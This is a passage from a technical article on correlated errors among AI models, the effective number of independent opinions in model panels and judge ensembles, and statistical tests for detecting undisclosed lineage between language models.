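They then estimated each model's chance of failing a question of difficulty $d$, $p_i(d)$ and $p_j(d)$. If the two models are independent given difficulty, they should both fail question $t$ with probability $p_i(d_t)\,p_j(d_t)$. The researchers averaged the difference between actual and expected joint failures, giving more weight to easy questions, where a shared failure is more telling. To see how large this average could get by chance, they simulated many sets of answers from independent models with the same $p_i$ and $p_j$.

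They treated the choice of wrong option in a similar way. If outsiders who fail a question mostly choose option B, two independent models will often both choose B. Suppose eight outsiders fail a four-option question, and six choose B, one C and one D. After adding one to each count, so that no option has zero probability, the shares are 7/11, 2/11 and 2/11. Two independent models that both fail would then choose the same option with probability

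$$\left(\tfrac{7}{11}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{2}{11}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{2}{11}\right)^2 \approx 0.47,$$

instead of the 0.33 that an even spread implies. Whether agreement on a tempting wrong option should count as similarity depends on the purpose. As evidence of descent it is weak, because the option also attracts strangers. For a customer who treats agreement as confirmation, it does the same harm whatever its cause.

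Kuai and colleagues tested 18 models from six families on 1,000 biology and psychology questions. They found strong dependence within families, especially among Llama models, but also across families, including between GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They don't claim to know the cause. Some of the dependence across families may reflect question difficulty that the method failed to remove, since the share of 16 outside models that fail a question is only a rough estimate of its difficulty. If each outside model has an even chance of failing, that share has a standard error of 0.125.

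If the outsiders exclude only the two models under test, they may still include those models' relatives. Suppose five of the 16 outsiders descend from Alder and fail a question that the other 11 pass. The question's estimated difficulty is then 0.31 instead of 0, and a failure shared by Birch and Cedar looks less surprising than it should. The outsiders should therefore exclude every known relative of either model. The same outsiders should also be used for the related pair and its matched unrelated pair, so that any error in the difficulty estimates affects both.

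### Controls and several null models

Even a perfect adjustment for difficulty would not show whether related models are alike because they inherited the same weights or because they learned from the same data. To find out, researchers need to train some models separately on the same data. This comparison is needed because shared data can matter more than a shared base model, as shared photographs did for Bommasani and colleagues' earring and necklace classifiers.

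Such controls rule out only some causes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes errors that come from the training sample from errors that come from the randomness of a training run. If a rare group makes up a share $p$ of the population, a random sample of $n$ people contains none of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. If the group is one person in 1,000 and the sample has 1,000 people, that probability is 37%. Every model trained on a sample that misses the group may fail it, and retraining from new random weights won't help. Increasing the sample to 5,000 people lowers the probability of missing the group to 0.7%.

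Two separately trained controls share the errors that come from the training sample but not those that come from the accidents of a single run, while two descendants of one base share both. If Birch and Cedar are no more alike than a pair of controls, common data is enough to explain their similarity. If they are more alike, the excess probably comes from shared weights. Pretraining controls for a large commercial model would be prohibitively expensive, but it is feasible for small models with published training data, such as the Pythia models in Tang and colleagues' work. A cheaper experiment would fine-tune several existing bases on several datasets and compare pairs that share only the base, only the dataset, both or neither.

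Jo and colleagues recommend choosing the null models on theoretical grounds, checking whether the conclusion holds under all of them, and investigating if it doesn't. For lineage, a reasonable set would be:

| What the null model allows for | What could still make relatives more alike than strangers |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Difficulty, tempting wrong options, common strengths, common training data, descent |
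| Accuracy and difficulty | Tempting wrong options, common strengths, common training data, descent |
| The same, plus the pull of each wrong option | Common strengths, common training data, descent |
| The same, plus a separate ability for each subject | Common training data, descent |
| Any number of abilities, estimated freely | Little or nothing, since the fit can absorb descent too |

The fourth row uses subjects that the analyst named in advance, such as law or chemistry, so that a family's peculiarities can't enter as an extra skill. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions* uses a more flexible method that places models and questions on a map and makes success depend on the distance between them. This describes specialisation well, but models from one family could end up close together simply because they are related, as they did in the two-ability fit.

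The comparison also depends on knowing which models are related. If a fraction $c$ of the supposedly unrelated pairs have a hidden connection, such as a common teacher, and are as alike as declared relatives, the measured gap is $1-c$ times the true one. If one in five of these pairs had such a connection, a true gap of 0.10 would appear as 0.08. Matching on accuracy could shrink the gap further if the most accurate models are also the most likely to have learned from one another.

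## How many independent opinions does a set of models contain?

A customer gains less from asking several models when their errors are correlated, whether because the models share a lineage or because the questions are hard. Three products count as one opinion if they always fail together and as three if their errors are independent. Most real sets fall in between, and a simple formula can estimate where.

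### The jury theorem

The usual argument for asking several models goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied majority votes in 1785. Suppose an odd number $n$ of voters choose between two answers, and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is then right with probability

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If $p$ is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises with $n$ and approaches 1. With voters who are right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time, a majority of nine 90.1%, and a majority of 101 more than 99.99%. If $p$ is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

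*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the original theorem's assumptions: two options, one vote each, equally accurate voters who do better than chance, and independence. Voters don't really need to be equally accurate, but independence is essential. It is also what makes a unanimous answer convincing. According to Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, $K$ independent advisers who all agree are right with probability

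$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^K},$$

which is 99.95% for nine advisers with an accuracy of 70%. Independent advisers seldom all agree, though. With twenty advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, but at least two advisers dissent from it in about 61% of cases. A large panel that hardly ever disagrees is therefore suspicious, unless the questions are easy.

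*Odds Law* (2026) considers voters whose errors are independent except for a shared cause, which sets each voter's chance of being right on a question. It proves that as voters are added, the majority's error rate approaches the share of questions on which that chance is below one half. In a large panel of products descended from Alder, the invented base model, each product might be right on 80% of ordinary questions but only 20% of those that fall into Alder's gaps. With a tenth of all questions in the gaps, each product is right 74% of the time overall. If the products' errors were independent, a big enough panel would almost never be wrong. Because they share Alder's gaps, the majority fails on nearly every question there, and its accuracy can't rise above about 90%.

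Philosophers and economists have disputed Condorcet's conclusions for similar reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes rival theorems in which a small group does best or even a very large group can be wrong.

### The Kish formula

Pollsters have a similar problem, because ten neighbours tend to give more similar answers than ten strangers. Leslie Kish, a survey statistician, set out the standard correction in 1965. To apply it to models, write 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer, and average over the $n$ models. If each model's record has variance $\sigma^2$ and the mean error correlation (phi) over all pairs is $r$, the average has variance

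$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\,r\bigr].$$

The average over $m$ independent models would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of independent models,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}.$$

A set of $n$ models whose opinions have correlation $r$ counts as $n$ independent opinions when $r$ is 0, and as one when $r$ is 1. As $n$ grows, the count approaches $1/r$. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand models count as about ten, and at 0.4 a set of any size counts as at most 2.5. This limit assumes that each new model is as correlated with the others as the existing ones are, so adding a less correlated model could raise it.

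Another version uses the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, of the table of correlations between models:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\lambda_{\max}}.$$

This eigenvalue measures how much of the variation in the models' errors follows a single common pattern. It is 1 if the errors are uncorrelated and $n$ if they are identical. When every pair has the same correlation, it equals $1 + (n-1)r$ and the two versions agree. Otherwise it is at least that large, so the eigenvalue version never gives a higher count than the other version.

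### Nine models from three families

Suppose a customer uses nine equally accurate models, three from each of three families. Errors correlate at 0.8 within a family and 0.3 across families (both figures are invented). Of the 36 pairs, 9 are within a family and 27 are across, so

$$r = \frac{9 \times 0.8 + 27 \times 0.3}{36} = 0.425, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.425} \approx 2.05.$$

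One model from each of the three families would give the equivalent of $3/(1 + 2 \times 0.3) \approx 1.88$ independent models, so the other six models add only about 0.17.

| Panel | Models | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| One from each of three families | 3 | 1.88 |
| Three from each of three families | 9 | 2.05 |
| One from each of four families | 4 | 2.11 |
| Seven from one family, one from each of two others | 9 | 1.57 |

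Adding one model from a fourth family raises the number of independent opinions more than adding six models from the original three families. Even an unlimited number of models from those three families would give only 2.14 independent opinions.

In the last row, adding six models from a family already represented in the panel of three lowers the effective number from 1.88 to 1.57, because every model has an equal vote and that family now has seven of the nine. Giving each of the seven a little under a fifth of the weight of each of the other two models would raise the effective number to 1.96.

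The invented correlations exaggerate how much shared lineage reduces the number of independent opinions, at least when "family" only means the same company. With Chen's MMLU-Pro averages (0.402 within companies and 0.380 across them), nine models from three companies count as 2.20 independent opinions, and nine from nine different companies count as 2.23. Nearly all of the reduction from nine comes from the correlation between models with no known relationship.

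### Nine judges

Developers often use a panel of models to grade other models' work. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how many independent votes such a panel contains. The nine judges came from seven families, with two models each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, every judge decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

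The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). An estimate based on eigenvalues gave 2.16. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. The difference is two pairs in a thousand, fewer than the 11 tied votes that Kohli's program settled arbitrarily.

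To estimate how accurate independent judges would have been, Kohli recorded how often each judge gave each label, given the correct answer and how much people had disagreed about the pair. A simulation then drew each judge's votes independently from those frequencies. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, 22 points more than the real panel. Unanimity was also much weaker evidence than the jury theorem predicts. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

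According to Kohli, shared difficulty explains only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer division of the pairs. Both figures are probably too low, because disagreement among people is only a rough guide to what models find hard. Some of the judges' errors are also debatable. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but 36 of these came from the third of the sample on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer. Ambiguity doesn't explain everything, though, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

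Kohli repeated the study on three other sets of 1,000 questions. SNLI has the same task with different sentences. The task in AlphaNLI is to choose which of two explanations fits a situation better, and in RewardBench it is to choose the better of two chatbot replies.

| Questions | Effective number | Panel accuracy | Best judge | Shortfall (points) | Effective number, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
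| MNLI (main study) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 22.0 | 5.79 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 14.0 | 4.78 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 7.6 | 4.03 |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 6.8 | – |

The effective number stays close to 2 while accuracy varies by more than 20 points. It barely changed when Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the labels or raised the sampling temperature (2.15 to 2.17). Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because a customer would need the answer key to identify that judge.

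The figures for people come from a simulation in which Kohli drew ten labels for each question from the hundred that people had given, treating the annotators as interchangeable. They therefore describe people picked at random, and ten colleagues with the same training might agree much more. Even so, they suggest that a panel can have more than two effective votes on these questions.

The study does not isolate the effect of shared lineage, because most pairs of judges came from different families. The two pairs from the same company had correlations of 0.437 and 0.435, compared with an average of 0.389 for the rest. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies: Claude and Gemini (0.603), GPT-4o and Claude (0.588), and Mistral and DeepSeek (0.564). The gap between same-company pairs and the rest was wider on RewardBench, at 0.109, but that figure is also based on only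 two same-company pairs.

More complex ways of combining the votes helped little. In Kohli's tests, neither weighting judges by accuracy nor estimating each judge's voting tendencies from the votes alone closed more than 11% of the gap to independent voting. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI.

### The count depends on the task

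Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American stocks, most of them in technology. In the 177 cases where all three made a call and the outcome was known, their errors correlated at 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to only 1.03 independent ones. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, whereas three independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

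These models nearly always advised buying. Advisers who do that will all be wrong whenever the price falls, whether or not they share a lineage, so their errors will have a correlation close to 1. The 1.03 therefore reflects a shared habit on one kind of question, in one market over nine months. On Kohli's sentence pairs, the errors of Claude and Gemini correlated at about 0.60.

The count also depends on its inputs. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026) asked five small models which of about 63,500 Linux software packages involve cryptography. The number of "yes" votes per package had a variance of 1.17, which is 3.1 times the 0.378 expected from independent votes. The five models therefore counted as $5/3.1 \approx 1.6$ independent models.

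The 1.6 from Hirsch and colleagues isn't directly comparable with Kohli's 2.18. They calculated it from votes, so it includes agreement on right answers, whereas Kohli used errors.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared two ways of counting effective agents, one based on the variety of answers and the other on whether the answers were right or wrong. They gave hard arithmetic problems to thirty copies of a small Qwen model. The variety of answers suggested about six effective agents when the copies revised their answers without seeing one another's work on the problem, but only 1.8 when they debated. The count based on right and wrong levelled off even without debate, because copies that give different wrong answers still get the same problems wrong. Of the changes they tried, only mixing models from different families raised that ceiling.

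Asking one model repeatedly is the extreme case of asking related models. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from the same model were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings. For the most consistent model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the equivalent number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

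### Same correlations, different majorities

The Kish formula needs only the correlation between pairs, but a majority vote also depends on how often three or more models fail together. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits Serguei Kaniovski with showing in 2010 that the same accuracies and pairwise correlations can produce very different majorities. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time and every pair has an error correlation of 0.25. The effective number is 2, but the results could look like either of these:

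| | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 64% | 12% | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| Panel B | 56% | 36% | 0% | 8% | 92% |

Panel A is less accurate than any one of its members. Panel B's members all fail together on 8% of questions, yet the panel is still more accurate than three independent models, which would be right 89.6% of the time. When one model in panel B fails alone, the other two outvote it. In panel A, two models tend to fail together, which gives the wrong answer a majority.

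To get a single answer, one has to assume something about these larger groups. Zhang assumes that the chance of being right varies from case to case according to a beta distribution, and that the models are otherwise independent. A majority of three is then right with probability

$$\frac{p\,\bigl(p + r(1-p)\bigr)\bigl(3 - 2p + r(2p-1)\bigr)}{1 + r},$$

which is 84.3% in this example.

Pairwise correlations seem to predict the performance of a panel of models fairly well. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, gathered 174,384 votes from 28 models that had to accept or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. They assumed that each vote depends on a hidden score, and that these scores are normally distributed and correlated across models. They estimated the correlations on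 half of the items and used them to predict the panels' losses on the other half. The predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.967 when each pair of models had its own correlation, 0.906 with a single shared factor, and 0.840 when the models were assumed to be independent. Reducing a panel to a single average correlation therefore probably loses some information, but less than ignoring correlation.

Under the same assumptions, the error rate of an unlimited number of models with accuracy $p$ approaches

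$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\rho$ the correlation between the hidden scores. Li and Hai's open-weight models from different families averaged about 0.58 on items that should be accepted. At 80% accuracy, that leaves an error rate of 13.5%, compared with 20% for one model. (Hidden-score correlations are larger than phi: here 0.58 corresponds to a phi of about 0.35, so only phi belongs in the Kish formula.)

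Li and Hai allow the correlation to differ between good and bad items. If models err together more on bad items than on good ones, overwhelming approval can be weaker evidence than a solid majority, because all the models may have missed the same flaw. They also tested whether models from one family had more correlated errors on bad items. After they adjusted for ability and task, the difference was not distinguishable from zero.

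### A high count does not make a panel accurate

Nine models that answer at random have nine effective votes, but their majority answer is useless. Voting can still help when the models are closely related. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) built three classifiers on the same model to identify members of the public in recordings of council meetings, giving each classifier different examples or context. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were made by that classifier alone, and the majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single classifier.

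Hirsch and colleagues saw a similar gain. They checked 390 packages by hand and scored each model on F1, which combines the share of flagged packages that are relevant with the share of relevant packages that the model flags. At first the majority vote scored 72%, below the best model's 77%. After they tailored the instructions to each model, the majority vote reached 86% and the best model 84%. They tuned and tested on the same 390 packages, so both later scores may be somewhat high. Improving each model's performance seems to have helped more than adding models would have, because at the models' estimated correlation of about 0.52, even an unlimited number of them would count as fewer than two independent ones.

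### Choosing a panel by what each member adds

Removing models from a panel one at a time shows whether each one helps. When Kohli did this, accuracy rose in six of nine cases. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro raised accuracy by 1.3 points, even though Gemini was more accurate than four of the other judges. Its errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o, so its vote often gave their wrong answer a majority.

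A customer building a panel from scratch can work in the other direction. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, start with the most informative model and keep adding whichever one contributes the most new information about the right answer. They measure this in bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If $Y$ is the right answer, $X_j$ the candidate's answer, $X_S$ the answers of the models already chosen, and $E$ the corresponding records of errors, the gain is

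$$I(Y;X_j) - I(X_j;X_S) + I(E_j;E_S),$$

provided that errors are equally likely whichever answer is right. $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalises a candidate whose answers the panel could already predict. But accurate models also agree because they are both right, so the second term alone would penalise good models. The third term corrects for this.

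Suppose the panel has one model that is right 80% of the time. It provides 0.28 bits of information. A second model of the same accuracy adds 0.18 bits if its errors are independent, but only 0.08 if the errors correlate at 0.4, about the level Kohli measured. An exact copy adds nothing, because the terms sum to $0.28 - 1 + 0.72 = 0$.

Turkmen and colleagues also proved that if models' errors were independent, the best panel of a given size would consist of the most accurate models. To test the method on real models, they turned 4,183 medical exam questions into 8,366 yes-or-no questions. They estimated the information terms for 12 models on 80% of these and tested the panels on the rest. They combined each panel's answers by looking up which answer had usually been right when the models gave that pattern of answers, rather than by majority vote.

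Their best panel had five models and an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. Four of the first picks by accuracy came from OpenAI. A rule that used only the first two terms chose several weak models for variety, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. On general-knowledge questions from MMLU, the method reached an error rate of 14.1% with six models, compared with 14.9% for the six most accurate. The gains were modest on film reviews, where the hidden-score correlation averaged 0.90.

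These improvements are small next to the cost of running several models. In the run for which Turkmen and colleagues list the chosen models, the best single model for the medical questions, GPT-5-chat, had an error rate of 16.9%, and adding four more models lowered it by only about 0.6 points. Using all 13 models on MMLU raised the error rate to about 17.1%, compared with 15.0% for GPT-4.1 alone in one run. Part of the reason is that 13 yes-or-no answers can form 8,192 patterns, and 8,000 training questions are too few to learn what each pattern means. A customer should therefore test each added model on questions that weren't used to choose it, and stop adding models when accuracy no longer improves.

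The method sometimes picks related models. In the listed medical run, its second choice was GPT-4.1, which comes from OpenAI, as does GPT-5-chat, because GPT-4.1's accuracy of 82.2% outweighed the overlap between the two. It then added Qwen, Kimi and Gemini models. On MMLU, its second, third and fourth choices came from other companies.

Without labelled questions, taking one model from each family is a sensible start, but it doesn't guarantee independent opinions. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of independent opinions was 1.93, lower than the average of 2.09 across all possible panels of seven. The best judges tended to fail on the same hard questions.

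## How can an undisclosed common origin be detected?

A customer who picks one model from each family has to rely on what developers disclose about their models' origins. Researchers have developed several tests for undisclosed relationships between models. What these tests can find depends on whether the tester has access to both models' weights, only their outputs, or the suspected parent's training data.

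### With both models' weights

Zhu and colleagues, who traced the mathematics model Llemma to Llama 2, published their test in February 2025. Its null hypothesis is that two models started from separate random weights. Rejecting it means one model inherited weights from the other, or both inherited them from a common ancestor.

The test relies on the fact that swapping two of a network's neurons, or hidden units, along with their connections leaves its output unchanged. In a Llama-style model, each layer contains a block that computes

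$$D\bigl(\sigma(Gx) \odot Ux\bigr),$$

where $x$ is the input, $G$, $U$ and $D$ are tables of weights, $\sigma$ is a fixed function and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each hidden unit has one row of $G$, one row of $U$ and one column of $D$. Random starting weights favour no particular order, and ordinary training treats all the units alike, so the finished model was equally likely to have its units in any order.

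The tester pairs each unit of one model with a similar unit of the other. If the models started separately, the pairing is a random shuffle. If they share inherited weights, unit 1 mostly pairs with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. With $h$ units, and $\pi(i)$ for the position of unit $i$'s partner, the rank correlation between the two orders is

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (\pi(i) - i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}.$$

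If a block has five units and the pairing is perfect except for two swapped neighbours, $r$ is 0.9. Only 5 of the 120 possible orders give a value at least that high, so the p-value is 4.2%. Real blocks have thousands of units, and the researchers combine the p-values from all the layers, so related models can produce extremely small p-values.

The test covered 21 models that share the architecture of the 7-billion-parameter Llama, which make 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had negligible p-values. For Llama 2 and Llemma, the p-value was below $10^{-300}$, even after Llemma's 750 billion tokens of further training. Between Llama 2 and four separately trained models, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.88. The tester can also choose the false-positive rate, because the distribution of p-values for unrelated models is known exactly. A threshold of one in a million will wrongly flag, on average,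 one unrelated pair in a million.

Common training data doesn't trigger the test. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different starting weights, and the p-values gave no consistent sign of a relationship at any of four checkpoints up to 18 billion tokens. For the same reason, the test can't detect distillation into a student with its own random starting weights, however much the student learned from its teacher. In the invented family, the test would link Birch to Cedar through Alder, but it would not link Cedar to Dogwood, which has its own base and was trained on Cedar's answers.

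Someone trying to hide a copied model could shuffle its hidden units, which takes almost no compute and leaves the outputs unchanged. A second version of the test allows for this by pairing the units twice, once by the activity that $G$ produces and once by the activity that $U$ produces. In a shuffled copy, both pairings recover the same shuffle. This version gives no exact p-values, but on 141 unrelated pairs its results were distributed much as p-values would be. It still detected a descendant of Llama 2 after the researchers replaced any one of its 32 blocks with a new one trained from scratch. It can also match individual layers, and it identified which layers Meta had probably kept when it cut Llama 3.1 8B down to make Llama 3.2 3B.

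### With outputs only

With a closed model, an outsider can only send prompts and study the replies. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, February 2025) proposed a test that needs only this access. The tester sends the same short random prompts to the suspected parent, the suspected child and a set of control models, and records only the first token of each reply. The tester infers descent if the suspected child matches the suspected parent significantly more often than it matches any control.

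The test was evaluated on two collections from Hugging Face, one of 10 base models with 1 to 4 billion weights and one of 57 smaller ones. Precision is the share of reported relationships that were real, and recall is the share of real relationships that the test found.

| Prompts | Larger models: precision | Larger models: recall | Smaller models: precision | Smaller models: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
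| 500 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

With 3,000 prompts, recall was 89% for the larger models and 82% for the smaller ones, and precision was between 90% and 95%. Using more prompts increased the number of real relationships detected, but also the number of false ones.

Unrelated models aren't all equally alike, so a tester can mistake similarity for descent. Suppose a model matches a suspected parent on 40% of prompts and the closest control on 37%, only because it and the suspected parent learned from more similar web pages. With 1,000 prompts, that gap has a p-value of 0.08, which isn't significant at the usual 5% level. With 3,000 prompts, the p-value is 0.008, and the test may report descent. The 5% limit on false positives accounts only for chance in the selection of prompts, not for a poor choice of controls,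 which can matter much more. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones.

Precision also depends on how many of the tested pairs are related, so it isn't a false-positive rate. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on 176 newer models from 16 families. The test found 146 of 160 real relationships and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs, a false-positive rate of about 0.04%. Even with a rate this low, nearly a third of the pairs flagged in a wide search would be unrelated if only one pair in a thousand were related. The true rate could also be several times higher, because this estimate rests on a single error.

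The suspected parent's developer can use stronger evidence, the order of the training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, October 2025) describes a test based on the fact that language models remember text seen later in training slightly better than text seen earlier. A fine-tuned copy keeps a faint trace of this pattern. The developer measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each passage in a sample of the training data, then correlates those probabilities with the passages' positions in training. If the developer shuffled the data at random and the suspect has no connection to that training run, any correlation is due to chance. Similar training data can't cause a false positive, because another company's model would have seen the passages in a different order.

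The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. For a correlation $r$ over $n$ passages, the distance from zero in standard errors is about $r\sqrt{n}$. With a correlation of 0.02 and 78,125 passages of 64 tokens each (5 million tokens in all), the distance is 5.6 standard errors, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about once in 90 million tests. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 5 million tokens for descendants of the OLMo models and 100,000 for descendants of the Pythia models. Of more than 40 fine-tuned models, all but six had p-values of $10^{-8}$ or less. The three weakest Pythia results came from models whose fine-tuning had also made them much worse than their base at predicting ordinary text. The test also revealed that one widely used Pythia model was trained on a different version of the data than its documentation states.

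Outsiders usually can't run this test because few companies publish their training data, let alone its order. The researchers suggest that a developer could disclose the order of one part, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that others can check a claim.

The tests so far look for one parent, but a model may have both a parent and a grandparent among the candidates. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, February 2026) describes a method that returns a set of possible ancestors. The method tests whether any candidate is unusually close to the model under test. If so, it moves the closest one into the set and repeats the test on the rest until none is unusually close.

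Testing all the candidates together avoids the buildup of false matches that comes with separate tests. If 50 unrelated candidates each have an independent 5% chance of a false match, at least one will match 92% of the time. Qiu and colleagues built their benchmark from 455 models and used 100,000 prompts. With two real ancestors among 50 candidates, the set the method returned contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 members on average, which implies an unrelated model in perhaps one set in six. In another experiment, half of the 200 cases had no ancestor among the candidates. Precision and recall both stayed above 0.97, so the method wrongly flagged at most about three of the 100 cases without an ancestor.

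The method's mathematical guarantee is narrower than these results. It is only that, as the number of prompts grows, the set will contain all the real ancestors with at least the chosen probability, here 95%. A set containing every candidate would also meet this guarantee, so an unrelated model could still enter the set because it learned from similar data.

### From related to descended

Evidence that two models are related doesn't establish which came first. Most similarity scores stay the same when the two models are swapped, so they can't distinguish a parent from a child. In September 2026, Li and colleagues proposed using a third related model to determine which came first, given the weights of all three.

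Suppose Birch and Cedar were each fine-tuned from Alder. Separate fine-tuning runs tend to move the weights in nearly unrelated directions, so the directions from Alder to Birch and from Alder to Cedar are almost at right angles. The directions from Birch to Alder and from Birch to Cedar are roughly similar, because both reverse Birch's update. If the two updates are equally long and exactly at right angles, the angle at Alder is 90° (cosine 0) and the angle at Birch is 45° (cosine 0.71). The model with the lower cosine is the parent.

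In general, let $\rho$ be the cosine between the two updates and $\lambda$ the length of Birch's update divided by that of Cedar's. The cosine at Alder is $\rho$, and the cosine at Birch is

$$\frac{\lambda - \rho}{\sqrt{\lambda^2 + 1 - 2\lambda\rho}}.$$

The second exceeds the first whenever $\rho < \lambda/2$. The rule can therefore fail if Birch's weights barely moved from Alder's while Cedar's moved far, or if both firms trained on similar material and pushed the weights in the same direction.

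Across Li and colleagues' 16 families, the cosine averaged 0.023 at parents and 0.553 at children. The method identified the correct parent in 95.3% of decisions with one witness, and in 99.4% when averaging over all available witnesses. A simpler rule, which picks the model with the smaller weights overall, was correct 76.9% of the time. Telling a parent and child from two siblings was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

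These figures apply only to models already known to be related, so the tester must establish that first. The correct answers came from what uploaders declared on Hugging Face. Most of the cases were a base and its direct child, and the researchers make no claims about deliberate tampering. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to expose one kind of deception, in which someone passes off a model's grandparent as its parent to gain credit for the descendant. The method needs the weights of the descendant and its supposed parent, as well as the weights from which the supposed parent's own training began.

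In November 2026, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, tried to recover whole family trees without access to weights. They need the probabilities that each model gives to chosen answers, which some commercial services reveal. Fine-tuning on a task makes that task's examples more probable, and later descendants partly keep the gain. For a candidate parent $f$ and child $m$, the researchers compute the average gain in log-probability on each task. With $\delta_{(1)}$ and $\delta_{(2)}$ for the two largest gains and $\delta_{\min}$ for the smallest, the score is

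$$s(f \to m) = \delta_{(1)} - \max\bigl(\delta_{(2)},\, |\delta_{\min}|\bigr).$$

A true parent should differ from its child on only one task. Suppose one firm trained Alder on emails to make Birch, and another firm trained Birch on contracts to make Hazel. From Birch to Hazel, the gain is 0.5 on contracts and 0 on emails, so the score is 0.5. From Alder to Hazel, the gains are 0.5 on contracts and 0.4 on emails, and the score is only 0.1. From Hazel back to Birch, performance on contracts falls by 0.5, and the score is −0.5. The main method, TRACE-Edge, then picks the family tree with the highest total score.

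Ogawa and colleagues tested this on 25 small trees they built, with seven or nine models in each. When they used the training examples as probes, TRACE-Edge named the right parent for 74% of models, compared with 62% for a method based on matching outputs. With other examples of the same tasks, which is all an outsider would normally have, the figures fell to 55.8% and 50.7%. This gap between the methods is small compared with the variation between trees. For the trees built on Llama 3.1 8B, TRACE-Edge got only 23% right, less than the 33% that calling every model a direct child of the root would get.

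The conditions were also favourable. The tester knew the root and the full list of tasks, no model was missing from the tree, and none was a merger of two others. By contrast, simply comparing the distances between weights recovered every link in these trees, but not the direction of the links. Reconstructing the family trees of commercial models from outputs alone is therefore still far from possible.

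### Why distillation is harder to prove

For a student model with its own base model, the evidence has to come from what it writes. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared models' replies with those of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, using prompts on general reasoning, mathematics and everyday instructions. A language model rated each pair of replies from 1 (very dissimilar) to 5 (very similar), considering style, logic and detail. The researchers also measured the overlap in two-word sequences.

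| Model | Rated similarity to GPT-4o | Two-word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 4.240 | 0.269 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.174 | 0.252 |
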